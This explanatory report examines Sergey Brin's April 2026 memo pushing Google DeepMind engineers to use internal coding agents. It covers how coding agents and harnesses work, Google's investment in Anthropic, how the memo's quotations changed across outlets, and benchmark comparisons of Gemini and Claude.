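# Sergey Brin's April 2026 memo to Google DeepMind on AI coding agents

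## Google, Anthropic and AI coding before the memo

In April 2026 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, sent a memo to staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Brin wrote that Google had to close a gap with its rivals in AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help. He also wanted every engineer on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, to use the company's own agents, and to be forced to if necessary. The news site The Information reported the memo that month, and only a few sentences of it are public. Much of the pressure on Google came from Anthropic, a San Francisco company whose coding agent, Claude Code, had won over many programmers, including some of Google's. Google also owned about a seventh of Anthropic and rented it computing power.

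### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit code, run tests and correct its own mistakes over many steps. It can work across a whole project, whereas simpler coding assistants use only the file a programmer has open. This lets the programmer give the agent a job and return later for the result.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the product's documentation, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. Tests in this sense are small programs that check whether the main program gives the right answers. Suppose that an online shop has a test for discounts, and that the test has started to fail. The job might go like this:

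1. The agent runs all the tests and finds that the discount test fails.
2. It reads the error message. The test expected a total of $90 and the program produced $100.
3. It searches the project for the code that calculates discounts and reads those files. One file refers to "members" and another, which someone changed recently, to "subscribers".
4. It plans a repair, which is to use the new word in both places.
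5. It edits the file.
6. It runs the tests again. The discount test now passes, but a test for refunds fails, because the refund code also used the old word. The agent reads the new error, edits that file too and runs the tests once more.

A chatbot could have suggested the same repair, but the programmer would then have had to find the right files, paste in the change, run the tests and report the second error to the chatbot.

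The model does only part of this work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the work is divided in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness first puts together a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single instruction from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

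A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "coding harness" only for the kind that programmers use, since other agents need harnesses too.

A good harness is hard to build, mainly because the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once, and a long job can fill it. Codex and Claude Code both deal with this by replacing the earlier conversation with something shorter. Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens, so an agent can break a rule late in a job that it followed at the start. Codex also sends the full history again at every step, so the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI avoids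 most of the extra computation by reusing work already done on the earlier part of the prompt, but this works only if that part stays exactly the same. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented the reuse.

The harness also limits the damage an agent can do. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the change. Depending on the settings, it asks permission before it acts or relies on a second AI system to block risky actions. These safeguards cannot reverse an action on an outside system, such as a change to a live database.

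A company can therefore fall behind in coding agents because its model chooses the wrong repair or because its harness fails to give a capable model the right file, so Google had to get both the model and the harness right.

### Brin, Google DeepMind and Gemini

Brin and Larry Page founded Google in September 1998, according to its parent company, Alphabet (2026). Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) still listed Brin as a board nominee, but he had given up his day-to-day role in late 2019. He later told an audience at Stanford University that he had felt himself "spiraling" after he stepped back. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, recounts that he started going in to work again when Google's headquarters reopened to employees, and was there three or four times a week by 2023. In February 2025, Brin sent staff an earlier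 memo about how hard they should work.

In 2026 Brin had no executive title, but he was influencing how Google trained its models and using his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards the areas he favoured, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). The Reuters investigation relies on anonymous sources, and Google declined to answer Reuters's questions about Brin's recent involvement. The account has some on-the-record support from Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in February 2026 that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", particularly on Gemini.

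Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and for years ran it alongside a second AI research group called Google Brain. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 surprised the company. In 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged the two groups into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Hassabis has said that computing power was a large part of the reason, because even Google did not have enough for two frontier projects. The merged laboratory builds Gemini, which Google sells to businesses and puts into its own products.

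Hassabis was still chief executive in April 2026, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, mostly ran Gemini from day to day. In June 2025 Pichai had also made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to him, to get Gemini into products across the company, as Albergotti (2025) revealed in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had taken over the development of Gemini models by about the same time, and one said that he had Brin's backing. In August 2026 Hassabis became chairman of the unit and Kavukcuoglu formally took over daily operations, as Fortune (2026) reported.

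### From Gemini 3 to Claude Mythos

Google looked strong at the start of 2026. It had released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the model appeared to beat its rivals on a range of standard tests. Alphabet's shares had risen by about 65% by the end of the year. In the February interview, Hassabis said, "We've really got into our groove."

Accounts differ on how far ahead Google was. Cai writes that Gemini "briefly overtook competitors", while the Reuters report carried by Euronext makes the weaker claim that the industry credited Gemini 3 with closing the gap. Both say that Anthropic and OpenAI then released further improvements and that Google was behind again within months.

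This showed most in coding. Anthropic and OpenAI had concentrated on tools for writing and debugging software, and businesses were paying for them, according to *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*, a Bloomberg article republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star in April 2026. Keith Zhai, a co-founder of the startup TinyFish, told Bloomberg that many Silicon Valley engineers switched between Claude Code and Codex to see which gave the better result, and that Google often did not come up. Some of Google's own engineers preferred Claude Code.

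Anthropic (2026) announced on April 6 that its run-rate revenue, meaning current sales projected over a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. These figures cover everything Anthropic sells, not just Claude Code.

Google had many coding products, arguably too many, including Gemini Code Assist, Gemini CLI, AI Studio, Firebase Studio and Jules. In 2025 it added Antigravity, a platform for coding agents, after paying $2.4 billion for staff and technology from the startup Windsurf. At least five parts of the company were pursuing AI coding, each with its own approach. Kathy Korevec, who had overseen Jules, left for OpenAI in April 2026 and wrote publicly about "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways". By then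 Kavukcuoglu was working with Google's main engineering team to combine the company's internal coding tools under Antigravity.

That explains Google's muddled set of products better than its weaker model. Two of Cai's sources blamed the weaker model on a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which together left fewer resources for coding. Four sources said bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals to release new models. Google declined to comment on these claims, which all come from insiders who spoke after the company had fallen behind, when it is easy to find reasons. Still, the complaint about computing capacity fits with Pichai's promise to Wall Street analysts in July 2026 that Google would add infrastructure to ease the constraints on its AI chips.

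Google had two reasons to worry about coding in particular. Zhai called it the easiest way to make money from AI. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, told Bloomberg that the company that wins at coding one year gets the raw data it needs to build the best model the next. If Gajwani is right, a short delay could grow, because programmers who work in Claude Code all day produce none of that data for Google.

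In April 2026, Anthropic previewed a powerful model, Claude Mythos. Brin spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall that month and urged Google DeepMind to move faster, one person familiar with his remarks told Cai.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google had been investing for years in Anthropic, the competitor it was trying to catch. The size of its stake was secret until 2025, when The New York Times saw court documents that put it at 14%. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google had invested more than $3 billion by then. The terms capped Google's stake at 15% and gave it no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a board observer.

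Google committed far larger sums to Anthropic in 2026. On April 24, the same month as the memo, it agreed to invest another $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation. It promised $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic went public that November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. After the sale, Google owned 13.4% of the company, a stake worth about $147 billion, according to the final prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Google had paid about $23 billion before the sale and about $10 billion as part of it, so its paper gain was about $114 billion. Its shares carry no votes, so it still has no say in how Anthropic uses the money. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the voting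 power on most matters that go to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on AI chips that Google designs, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), as well as on chips from Amazon and Nvidia. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (October 2025), Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. A second agreement, with Google and the chip company Broadcom, followed on April 6, 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom put the additional capacity at roughly 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, depending on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

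Under its agreements with Google, Anthropic must pay a minimum of roughly $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, whether or not it uses everything it pays for. That averages more than $16 billion a year. Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider, but Anthropic has guaranteed it a smaller sum of at least $110 billion over ten years.

Google also sells Claude to businesses through their Google Cloud accounts and keeps a fee. Sales through the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warned that they might put their own computing needs first.

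Google DeepMind had reason to worry about Google renting chips to Anthropic. TPUs were scarce in 2026, and one of Cai's sources described tension between DeepMind and Google's cloud division over who should get them. The cloud division earns money by renting TPUs to customers such as Anthropic, but Gemini's engineers also need them to train their models. Gemini could probably have used at least some of the computing power that went into Claude.

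## What the memo said and how it is known

Two sentences of Brin's memo are public. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) quotes one, in which Brin wrote that "to win the final sprint" Google "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and "turn our models into primary developers". The other is about staff, and The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* quotes it most fully: "every Gemini engineer must be forced to use internal agents for complex, multistep tasks."

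In plainer words, Brin thought Google's models were not good enough at carrying long jobs through to a working result. He wanted the models to write most of the code, with people directing and checking them. Some of this is interpretation, because the memo's public sentences don't define "agentic execution" or "primary developers".

Brin doesn't mention Anthropic in either sentence. The headline of TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* has him saying that Gemini is behind Claude, and The Verge's headline is similar, but in the public text he refers only to "the gap". Anthropic is the obvious candidate because the article that revealed the memo also reported that researchers at Google DeepMind thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini. Brin may also have been thinking of OpenAI's Codex.

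The rest of the memo is not public, so it is unclear how Brin measured the gap, whether he set a deadline, or what he wanted to happen to engineers who refused to use the agents. His memo of February 2025 is much easier to judge because The Verge printed the whole text.

### The report in The Information

Both sentences come from one article, Erin Woo's *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models* in The Information. The article is paywalled, so most people know the memo from other outlets' summaries.

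The article came out on Monday, April 20, 2026, according to AIChief's *Sergey Brin*, a short item based on The Verge's. VibecodedThis's *Google Formed a Strike Team to Catch Claude Code* dates the article to April 21, possibly because the writer saw it a day late. *Anthropic Closes In* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, refers to a "Monday report". It was published on Monday, April 27, but "Monday" cannot mean that day because Android Authority had already covered the story on April 22.

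None of these outlets gives the memo's date, though Wallstreetcn calls it "recent". "April" in "the April memo" refers to when the public learned of it, and Brin could have sent it somewhat earlier.

The Verge and Wallstreetcn write that Brin addressed the memo to Google DeepMind employees. TechRadar similarly describes the readers as the company's AI engineers and researchers. It is not clear whether everyone at DeepMind received it or only those working on Gemini.

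All of these outlets credit The Information, so their articles add no evidence that Brin wrote the quoted words. The outlets also do not say whether Woo saw the whole memo or got extracts from a source.

There are still decent reasons to accept the two sentences. Google did not dispute the memo in the published parts of the statement it gave The Information for the article. Reporting by others, from their own sources, also supports the memo's message, though not its exact words. Bloomberg reported on April 21 that concern about Google's position in AI coding was growing, particularly at DeepMind, and in August Cai wrote that Brin had been telling key staff for several months to catch up.

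### How the wording changed

The exact words matter because so few are public, and other sites began to alter them within days. One change was to the end of the "final sprint" sentence. Android Authority closes the quotation after "primary developers". The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* adds "of code" and TechRadar adds "of final code", but both put these words outside the quotation marks. VibecodedThis puts "of final code" inside them, attributing the phrase to Brin.

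| Outlet | Words attributed to Brin | Words added outside the quotation marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Android Authority | "turn our models into primary developers" | none |
| The Decoder | "turn our models into primary developers" | of code |
| TechRadar | "turn our models into primary developers" | of final code |
| VibecodedThis | "turn our models into primary developers of final code" | none |
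| Wallstreetcn | "make our models the primary developers of code" | none |

"Final code" could mean the finished code that goes into Google's products, as opposed to drafts and experiments. If Brin wrote the phrase, he was making a more specific demand. It is safer to assume that he did not, or at least that Woo did not quote him using it.

Some retellings also misquote "bridge the gap" as "close the gap". The meaning is nearly the same, but "bridge" is the word to use when searching for the original.

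Wallstreetcn's version differs more. It quotes Brin as writing that staff "must actively transform to bridge the gap in agent execution". The difference probably comes from translation. Wallstreetcn also changed Google's "tremendous adoption" to "significant adoption" and kept the quotation marks, so its quotations seem to have gone from English into Chinese and back. However, *Can Google Catch Up?*, from the Chinese outlet Machine Heart, says that Brin demanded "an aggressive shift", and nothing similar appears in the English-language outlets. The two Chinese outlets may have shared a translation, or Woo may have quoted or paraphrased a little more of the memo than the English-language outlets repeated.

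News reports made the order to use agents softer and broader. The Decoder's summary says Brin "required" engineers to use them, which is less blunt than "forced". heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* says he urged "employees" to use them, although the quoted sentence covers only Gemini engineers, and most people at Google do not work on Gemini.

The website WebProNews prints a longer quotation about "dogfooding", which means having a company's staff use its own products to find faults. No reliable outlet has published this passage, so it should not count as evidence of what Brin wrote.

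### Whether Brin wrote about "AI takeoff"

According to many accounts of the memo, Brin's real aim was "AI takeoff", or AI that can improve itself, but the phrase appears to be Woo's. TechRadar quotes her as writing that "The end goal is AI takeoff" and that this was a particular focus of Brin's. It also quotes her explanation that a strong coding agent, combined with AI that can solve mathematical problems and run experiments, might one day automate much of the work of AI researchers and engineers.

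Wallstreetcn presents that explanation as something Brin "stated". The Decoder writes that he told employees better coding was a stepping stone to AI that improves itself, but doesn't say whether he did so in the memo. The Verge writes only that he "apparently" saw it that way.

The Decoder may be right, since Woo could have been summarising a part of the memo that she did not quote. Brin had already expressed the idea in the February 2025 memo, where he wrote that "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It is therefore fair to say that Brin wanted Google to reach takeoff, but no quotation shows that he argued for it in the 2026 memo.

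### The strike team

Woo's article was mainly about Google's new "strike team", a group of researchers and engineers at Google DeepMind whose job was to make Gemini better at coding. The outlets that summarised the article describe the memo and the team together, but none says that Brin used the memo to announce the team, or which came first.

Sebastian Borgeaud, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, led the group. He had previously run pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text and code. McNamee reports in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* that three people told The Information that Borgeaud was in charge, while one said that Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved.

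The better-sourced account is that Brin was involved with the team in some way, which could mean anything from regular meetings to working on the models himself. Other sites give him a more specific role. VibecodedThis says in its headline that he is running the team. Machine Heart's headline also says he is leading it, although the article names Borgeaud as the leader. Wallstreetcn describes Brin as "secretly" assembling the group.

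The team concentrated on long and complex programming tasks, such as writing new software from scratch. These require a model to read many files and work out what the user wants. Repairing the online shop's discount test, as in the earlier example, is much easier because the agent has an error message to start from, and the work is finished when all the tests pass. If an engineer asks for a new system for handling refunds, the agent has to decide what the system should do, how it should fit with the rest of the shop and which tests would show that it works. An early mistake can spoil hours of later work.

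Google also wanted models that worked better with its own code. Until then it had designed its coding models mainly for outside customers. Google's private code is very different from the public code that companies normally use to train coding agents, according to The Decoder, so a model may do well on public projects and still do poorly inside Google. For instance, it might use a popular public tool where Google's engineers use one they built themselves. Training on the private code should reduce such mistakes.

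However, Google cannot release a model trained in this way. heise online gives trade secrets as the reason. Customers would benefit only indirectly, if the internal model helped Google's engineers build better public ones. Google could therefore catch up with Anthropic in the tools its own engineers used while customers comparing Gemini with Claude noticed no improvement. Outsiders would have no easy way to check whether the internal tools had caught up.

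Accounts of why Google formed the team are vague. McNamee mentions pressure from Anthropic's recent models, and Machine Heart names one of them, Claude Opus 4.7. The team began as a short-term group, but within months Google gave it a more formal structure and a wider remit, according to The Information's *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team*.

### The April town hall

The memo is easy to confuse with the town hall at which Brin urged Google DeepMind to move faster, because both are associated with April 2026. Woo reported the memo that month, and Cai first reported the town hall in August. Cai wrote that Brin's remarks there had not been public before, and noted separately that other outlets had already covered his "coding push".

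The sentences about "agentic execution" and forcing engineers to use agents come from the memo. Cai does not quote Brin using either phrase at the town hall. Neither the memo nor the town hall has a published date, so it is unclear which came first.

### Google's response

A Google spokesperson told The Information that the company was seeing "tremendous adoption" of its internal coding tools. Android Authority quotes more of the statement: "Their use has been turbocharging our model and AI tooling development". The spokesperson added that Google was "really focused here". In the published parts of the statement, Google neither confirms nor denies that Brin wrote the memo, and it does not respond to the claim that its researchers preferred Anthropic's tools.

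If engineers had adopted the tools as eagerly as the spokesperson implied, Brin would have had little reason to write that anyone "must be forced" to use them. The spokesperson's statement could still be accurate if engineers used AI every day for small jobs, such as finishing a line of code or explaining an error, but did the long ones themselves. Brin's order applied only to "complex, multistep tasks", while "adoption" could refer to either kind of use. Google ranked the use of its internal coding tool, Jetski, on a leaderboard, so it had figures that might have helped clarify this, but the quoted statement contains no numbers.

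## What "agentic execution" means and how far behind Google was

Brin most likely used "agentic execution" to mean a model's ability to carry a long job through to a working result with little human help. The best clue is that his order covered "complex, multistep tasks". A model can be good at other kinds of programming work and still be poor at this.

In the online shop example, code completion means that an engineer starts typing the line that subtracts a discount and the model finishes it. The engineer can see right away whether the line is correct. The engineer might instead ask where the shop calculates refunds, and the model would explain without changing anything. A contest problem can be much harder than either of these, but it is short and includes everything the model needs. For example, the model might be given a list of prices and coupons and have to write a program that finds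 the lowest total. Nobody has to maintain the program after the contest.

Now suppose the engineer writes "let customers pay with gift cards" and leaves the model to work alone. The model has to find the payment code, decide what happens when someone returns a lamp they bought with a gift card, change several files, write tests and notice that one of its changes has broken the discounts. Doing all of this is called agentic execution. It draws on the other skills, since an agent that misreads the refund code will probably change it wrongly, but it also requires the model to keep working for a long time without losing track of the job.

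### How small errors add up

Suppose that adding gift cards takes 100 steps, that every step has the same chance of being right, and that a single wrong step ruins the job. The chance of finishing is then the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself 100 times:

- At 99% per step, 0.99^100 is about 0.37, so the agent succeeds about 37% of the time.
- At 97% per step, 0.97^100 is about 0.05, so the agent succeeds about 5% of the time.

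On a ten-step job, the same two agents would succeed about 90% and 74% of the time. An engineer who tried both on short jobs might think they were fairly similar, but on the 100-step job the better agent succeeds almost eight times as often.

This calculation leaves out repairs. The 97% agent makes three mistakes in every 100 steps on average. If it notices and repairs two out of three, only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of success rises from 5% to 37%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is 74%. Getting better at noticing mistakes can help as much as making fewer of them. When the agent repaired the shop's discounts, it overlooked the refund code until a test failed. Mistakes with gift cards are harder to notice because an agent that has misunderstood the request may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and all of them will pass.

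The calculation is also wrong to assume that mistakes happen at random. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models do long tasks, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small risk of error, nearly all of the tasks would have had mixed results. Some tasks seem to contain something a particular model cannot do, however often it tries.

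### The gap on public tests

Google's best public model in April 2026 was Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, four days before The Information revealed the memo. The company conceded that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Claude Mythos, which it was keeping from the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). It is unclear when Brin wrote the memo, so he could have been comparing Gemini with any of these three Claude models.

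| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Same harness? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 68.5% | 65.4% | 69.4% | Yes for Gemini and Opus 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, independent run | 46.1% | 51.9% | no score | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro, companies' own figures | 54.2% | 53.4% | 64.3% | Not necessarily |
| METR time horizon, 50% success | 6.4 hours | 12.0 hours | not measured | Not necessarily |
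| METR time horizon, 80% success | 90 minutes | 70 minutes | not measured | Not necessarily |
| SWE Atlas, questions about code | 13.5 | 30.0 | no score | Yes |

**Terminal-Bench 2.0** consists of tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's official description, published in February, reports scores for Gemini and Opus 4.6. Google ran both in a harness called Terminus-2, and Gemini scored three points higher. DataNorth's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7* reports a score for Opus 4.7 that is only about a point above Gemini's and may come from a different harness. Gemini was further behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 75.1%.

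**SWE-bench Pro** is closer to the gift-card job. Scale AI built it from changes that programmers had made to real software projects to fix a bug or add a feature. The agent gets the code from before the change and a written description of what to do. The programmers' own solutions altered 107 lines in four files on average. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, an agent succeeds only if the tests for the new behaviour pass and the old tests still pass. The public version has 731 tasks.

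Scale ran Gemini and Opus 4.6 in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, and Opus scored about six points higher. Each score has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the true difference could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The companies' own figures put Gemini slightly ahead. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran Opus 4.6 in the Terminus-2 harness and reported a score of 56.7% in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, compared with 53.4% from Anthropic and 51.9% from Scale. These scores for Opus differ by up to 4.8 points, almost as much as its lead over Gemini in Scale's test.

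The lead became much clearer with Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance* (2026). That is ten points above the score Google had published for Gemini. The choice of harness may account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because CAIS's scores for two earlier Opus models came within about three points of Anthropic's.

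The test also has faults. OpenAI later checked the public tasks and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details missing from the task description, and others are so weak that half-finished work passes. That makes about 220 broken tasks, while Opus 4.6 led by only about 42 tasks in Scale's run. Its lead is therefore uncertain, although the broken tasks may have affected both models equally.

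**METR's time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. METR paid professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that relates success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% and 80%. It added Gemini 3.1 Pro to its results on April 15, 2026. The figures in the table come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October.

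Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours is nearly double Gemini's, but it is very uncertain. The range is 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus and 3.9 to 11.6 hours for Gemini. METR had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Opus could do some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where Opus's abilities ended. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20.

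At 80% success, Gemini was slightly ahead, though the ranges overlap almost completely. Brin may have had more reason to care about this figure, because engineers who have to redo half of an agent's work will soon stop using it. METR picks a harness to suit each model, so its results compare the models near their best but do not separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

Gemini's worst result was on **SWE Atlas**, in which agents answer difficult questions about a body of code. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* reports that it scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6 in the same harness. The test measures understanding, but an agent has to understand the shop's payment code before it can safely add gift cards.

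Gemini also did badly on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks that uses Elo ratings, as chess does. In Google's own February results, Gemini scored 1317 and Opus 4.6 scored 1606. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus would win about 84% of direct comparisons.

### Where Gemini led

Google also had good results. Gemini was rated 2887 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of contest problems, far above the 2393 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Google gave no Claude score for that test. Gemini beat Opus 4.6 by 59% to 52% on scientific programming and by 77.1% to 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. It also cost less to run. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini scored 57 points at a cost of $892 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Opus 4.6 scored 53 at $2,486.

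Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on some agent tests. It scored 69.2% to Opus's 59.5% on MCP Atlas, which requires a model to use several tools in sequence, and 33.5% to 29.8% on APEX-Agents, a test of long professional tasks. These results suggest that Gemini was not simply bad at long jobs. Google chose which tests to publish, but it included several that Opus won, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Gemini kept its lead on MCP Atlas only until April, when Opus 4.7 scored 77.3%.

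Gemini scored 80.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents. But by then the test could no longer separate the best models. OpenAI, which had helped create it, abandoned it that February and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One reason was that some of the problems were flawed. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500, choosing ones that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every fair problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve by solving fair problems.

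The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The problems come from public code, which companies use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test how much three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. Given only the identification number of one problem, Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct repair, with the right line numbers. A high score could therefore come from memory, which would not help a model work on unfamiliar code.

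On these tests, Gemini was roughly level with Opus 4.6 in some kinds of agent work and clearly behind in others. That gap seems too small to explain Brin's alarm. He may have been comparing Gemini with Opus 4.7 or Mythos, or looking at how it performed on Google's own code, which public tests do not cover. Models that score about the same on public code can differ on private code. Scale found that two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.1% and 22.7% on public code, but 14.9% and 17.8% on private code from startups.

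### Whether the model or the harness was at fault

Google could have been behind in any of four areas: the base model produced by pretraining, the later training that rewards the model's successful attempts at many tasks, the harness, or the product that programmers use. Each would need a different fix, and the evidence doesn't always point to the same area.

The base model was probably not the main problem. Gemini did well on contest problems, puzzles and academic questions, which would be surprising if its basic knowledge and reasoning were weak. This evidence is indirect, because these tests measure the model after all its training.

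The SWE Atlas results suggest that Gemini lagged because of its later training. Gemini and Opus 4.6 used the same harness, so the difference must come largely from the models. Claude Code added little to Anthropic's lead, since moving Opus to it from mini-swe-agent raised Opus's score only from 30.0 to 33.3, while Gemini scored 13.5. A model that can solve contest problems but gets lost in a large codebase has probably had too little practice with such code. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Google's later training of Gemini 3.1 Pro covered multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. These would help more with contests than with large codebases, although Google may have done other training that it did not describe.

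The harness matters more on Terminal-Bench. Gemini scored 68.5% in the Terminus-2 harness, 74.8% in Terminus-KIRA and 80.2% in TongAgents. The Terminus-KIRA and TongAgents scores appear in *Terminus-KIRA / Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *TongAgents / Gemini 3.1 Pro*, two entries dated April 27, 2026, on Codesota, a site that collects test results. The same model therefore gained almost 12 points from better software around it, much more than the one-point gap between Gemini in Terminus-2 and Opus 4.7.

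OpenAI's models benefited from their harness too. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in Terminus-2, below Gemini, but 77.3% in OpenAI's own Codex. CAIS found that moving OpenAI's models from Terminus-2 to Codex also raised their scores on SWE-bench Pro, by 4 to 25 points. A company that develops its model and harness together can get a lot more out of the model. Google could do this with Antigravity, but spreading its effort over so many products may have made it harder.

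A good model in a good harness can still be a poor product if users can't get enough computing power to run it. A former employee said in the Bloomberg article in The Star that engineers at Google who tried the internal coding tools often hit capacity limits because too many people were competing for computing power. If an engineer hits a limit when an agent is halfway through the gift-card job, the job stops, however capable Gemini may be. A benchmark would not detect this problem because the people running it make sure the model has enough computing power.

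Later training seems to account for the largest part of Google's gap with Anthropic, judging mainly by SWE Atlas and Scale's run of SWE-bench Pro. Comparing models in a shared harness is not perfectly fair, since the harness may suit one company's model better. Still, it would have to put Gemini at a very large disadvantage to explain a score less than half of Opus's.

### Why Google fell behind

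The overlapping products are the easiest explanation to confirm, since anyone could count them. Several unnamed staff complained about them to Bloomberg, and Kathy Korevec did so under her own name. But the products cannot have directly caused Gemini's low scores in mini-swe-agent, which uses none of them. They may have done indirect harm by dividing Google's engineers among several teams and leaving each product with fewer users to learn from. Bloomberg notes that having several products may also have helped, by giving Google more chances to find one that worked.

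The four people who complained to Cai about slow releases are all anonymous, and the release dates up to April only weakly support their complaint. From November 2025 to mid-April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, while Google released Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. But Opus 4.7 came out just before the memo became public, and it turned a near tie on the companies' SWE-bench Pro figures into a ten-point lead for Anthropic.

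Google's longer delays came afterwards. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May, missed release dates in June and July, and still had not released the model by early August. Cai's sources said Google delayed it because it trailed rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding. If so, the weak coding caused the delay rather than resulting from it.

A more basic explanation is that Google put other things first. In the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) quotes a DeepMind engineer who said that Google "dropped the ball a little bit" on coding. The engineer traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Only this one anonymous source describes what Google was doing instead. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed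 to make coding a priority, so that broader complaint has better support. However, they were explaining the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, and they too spoke with hindsight.

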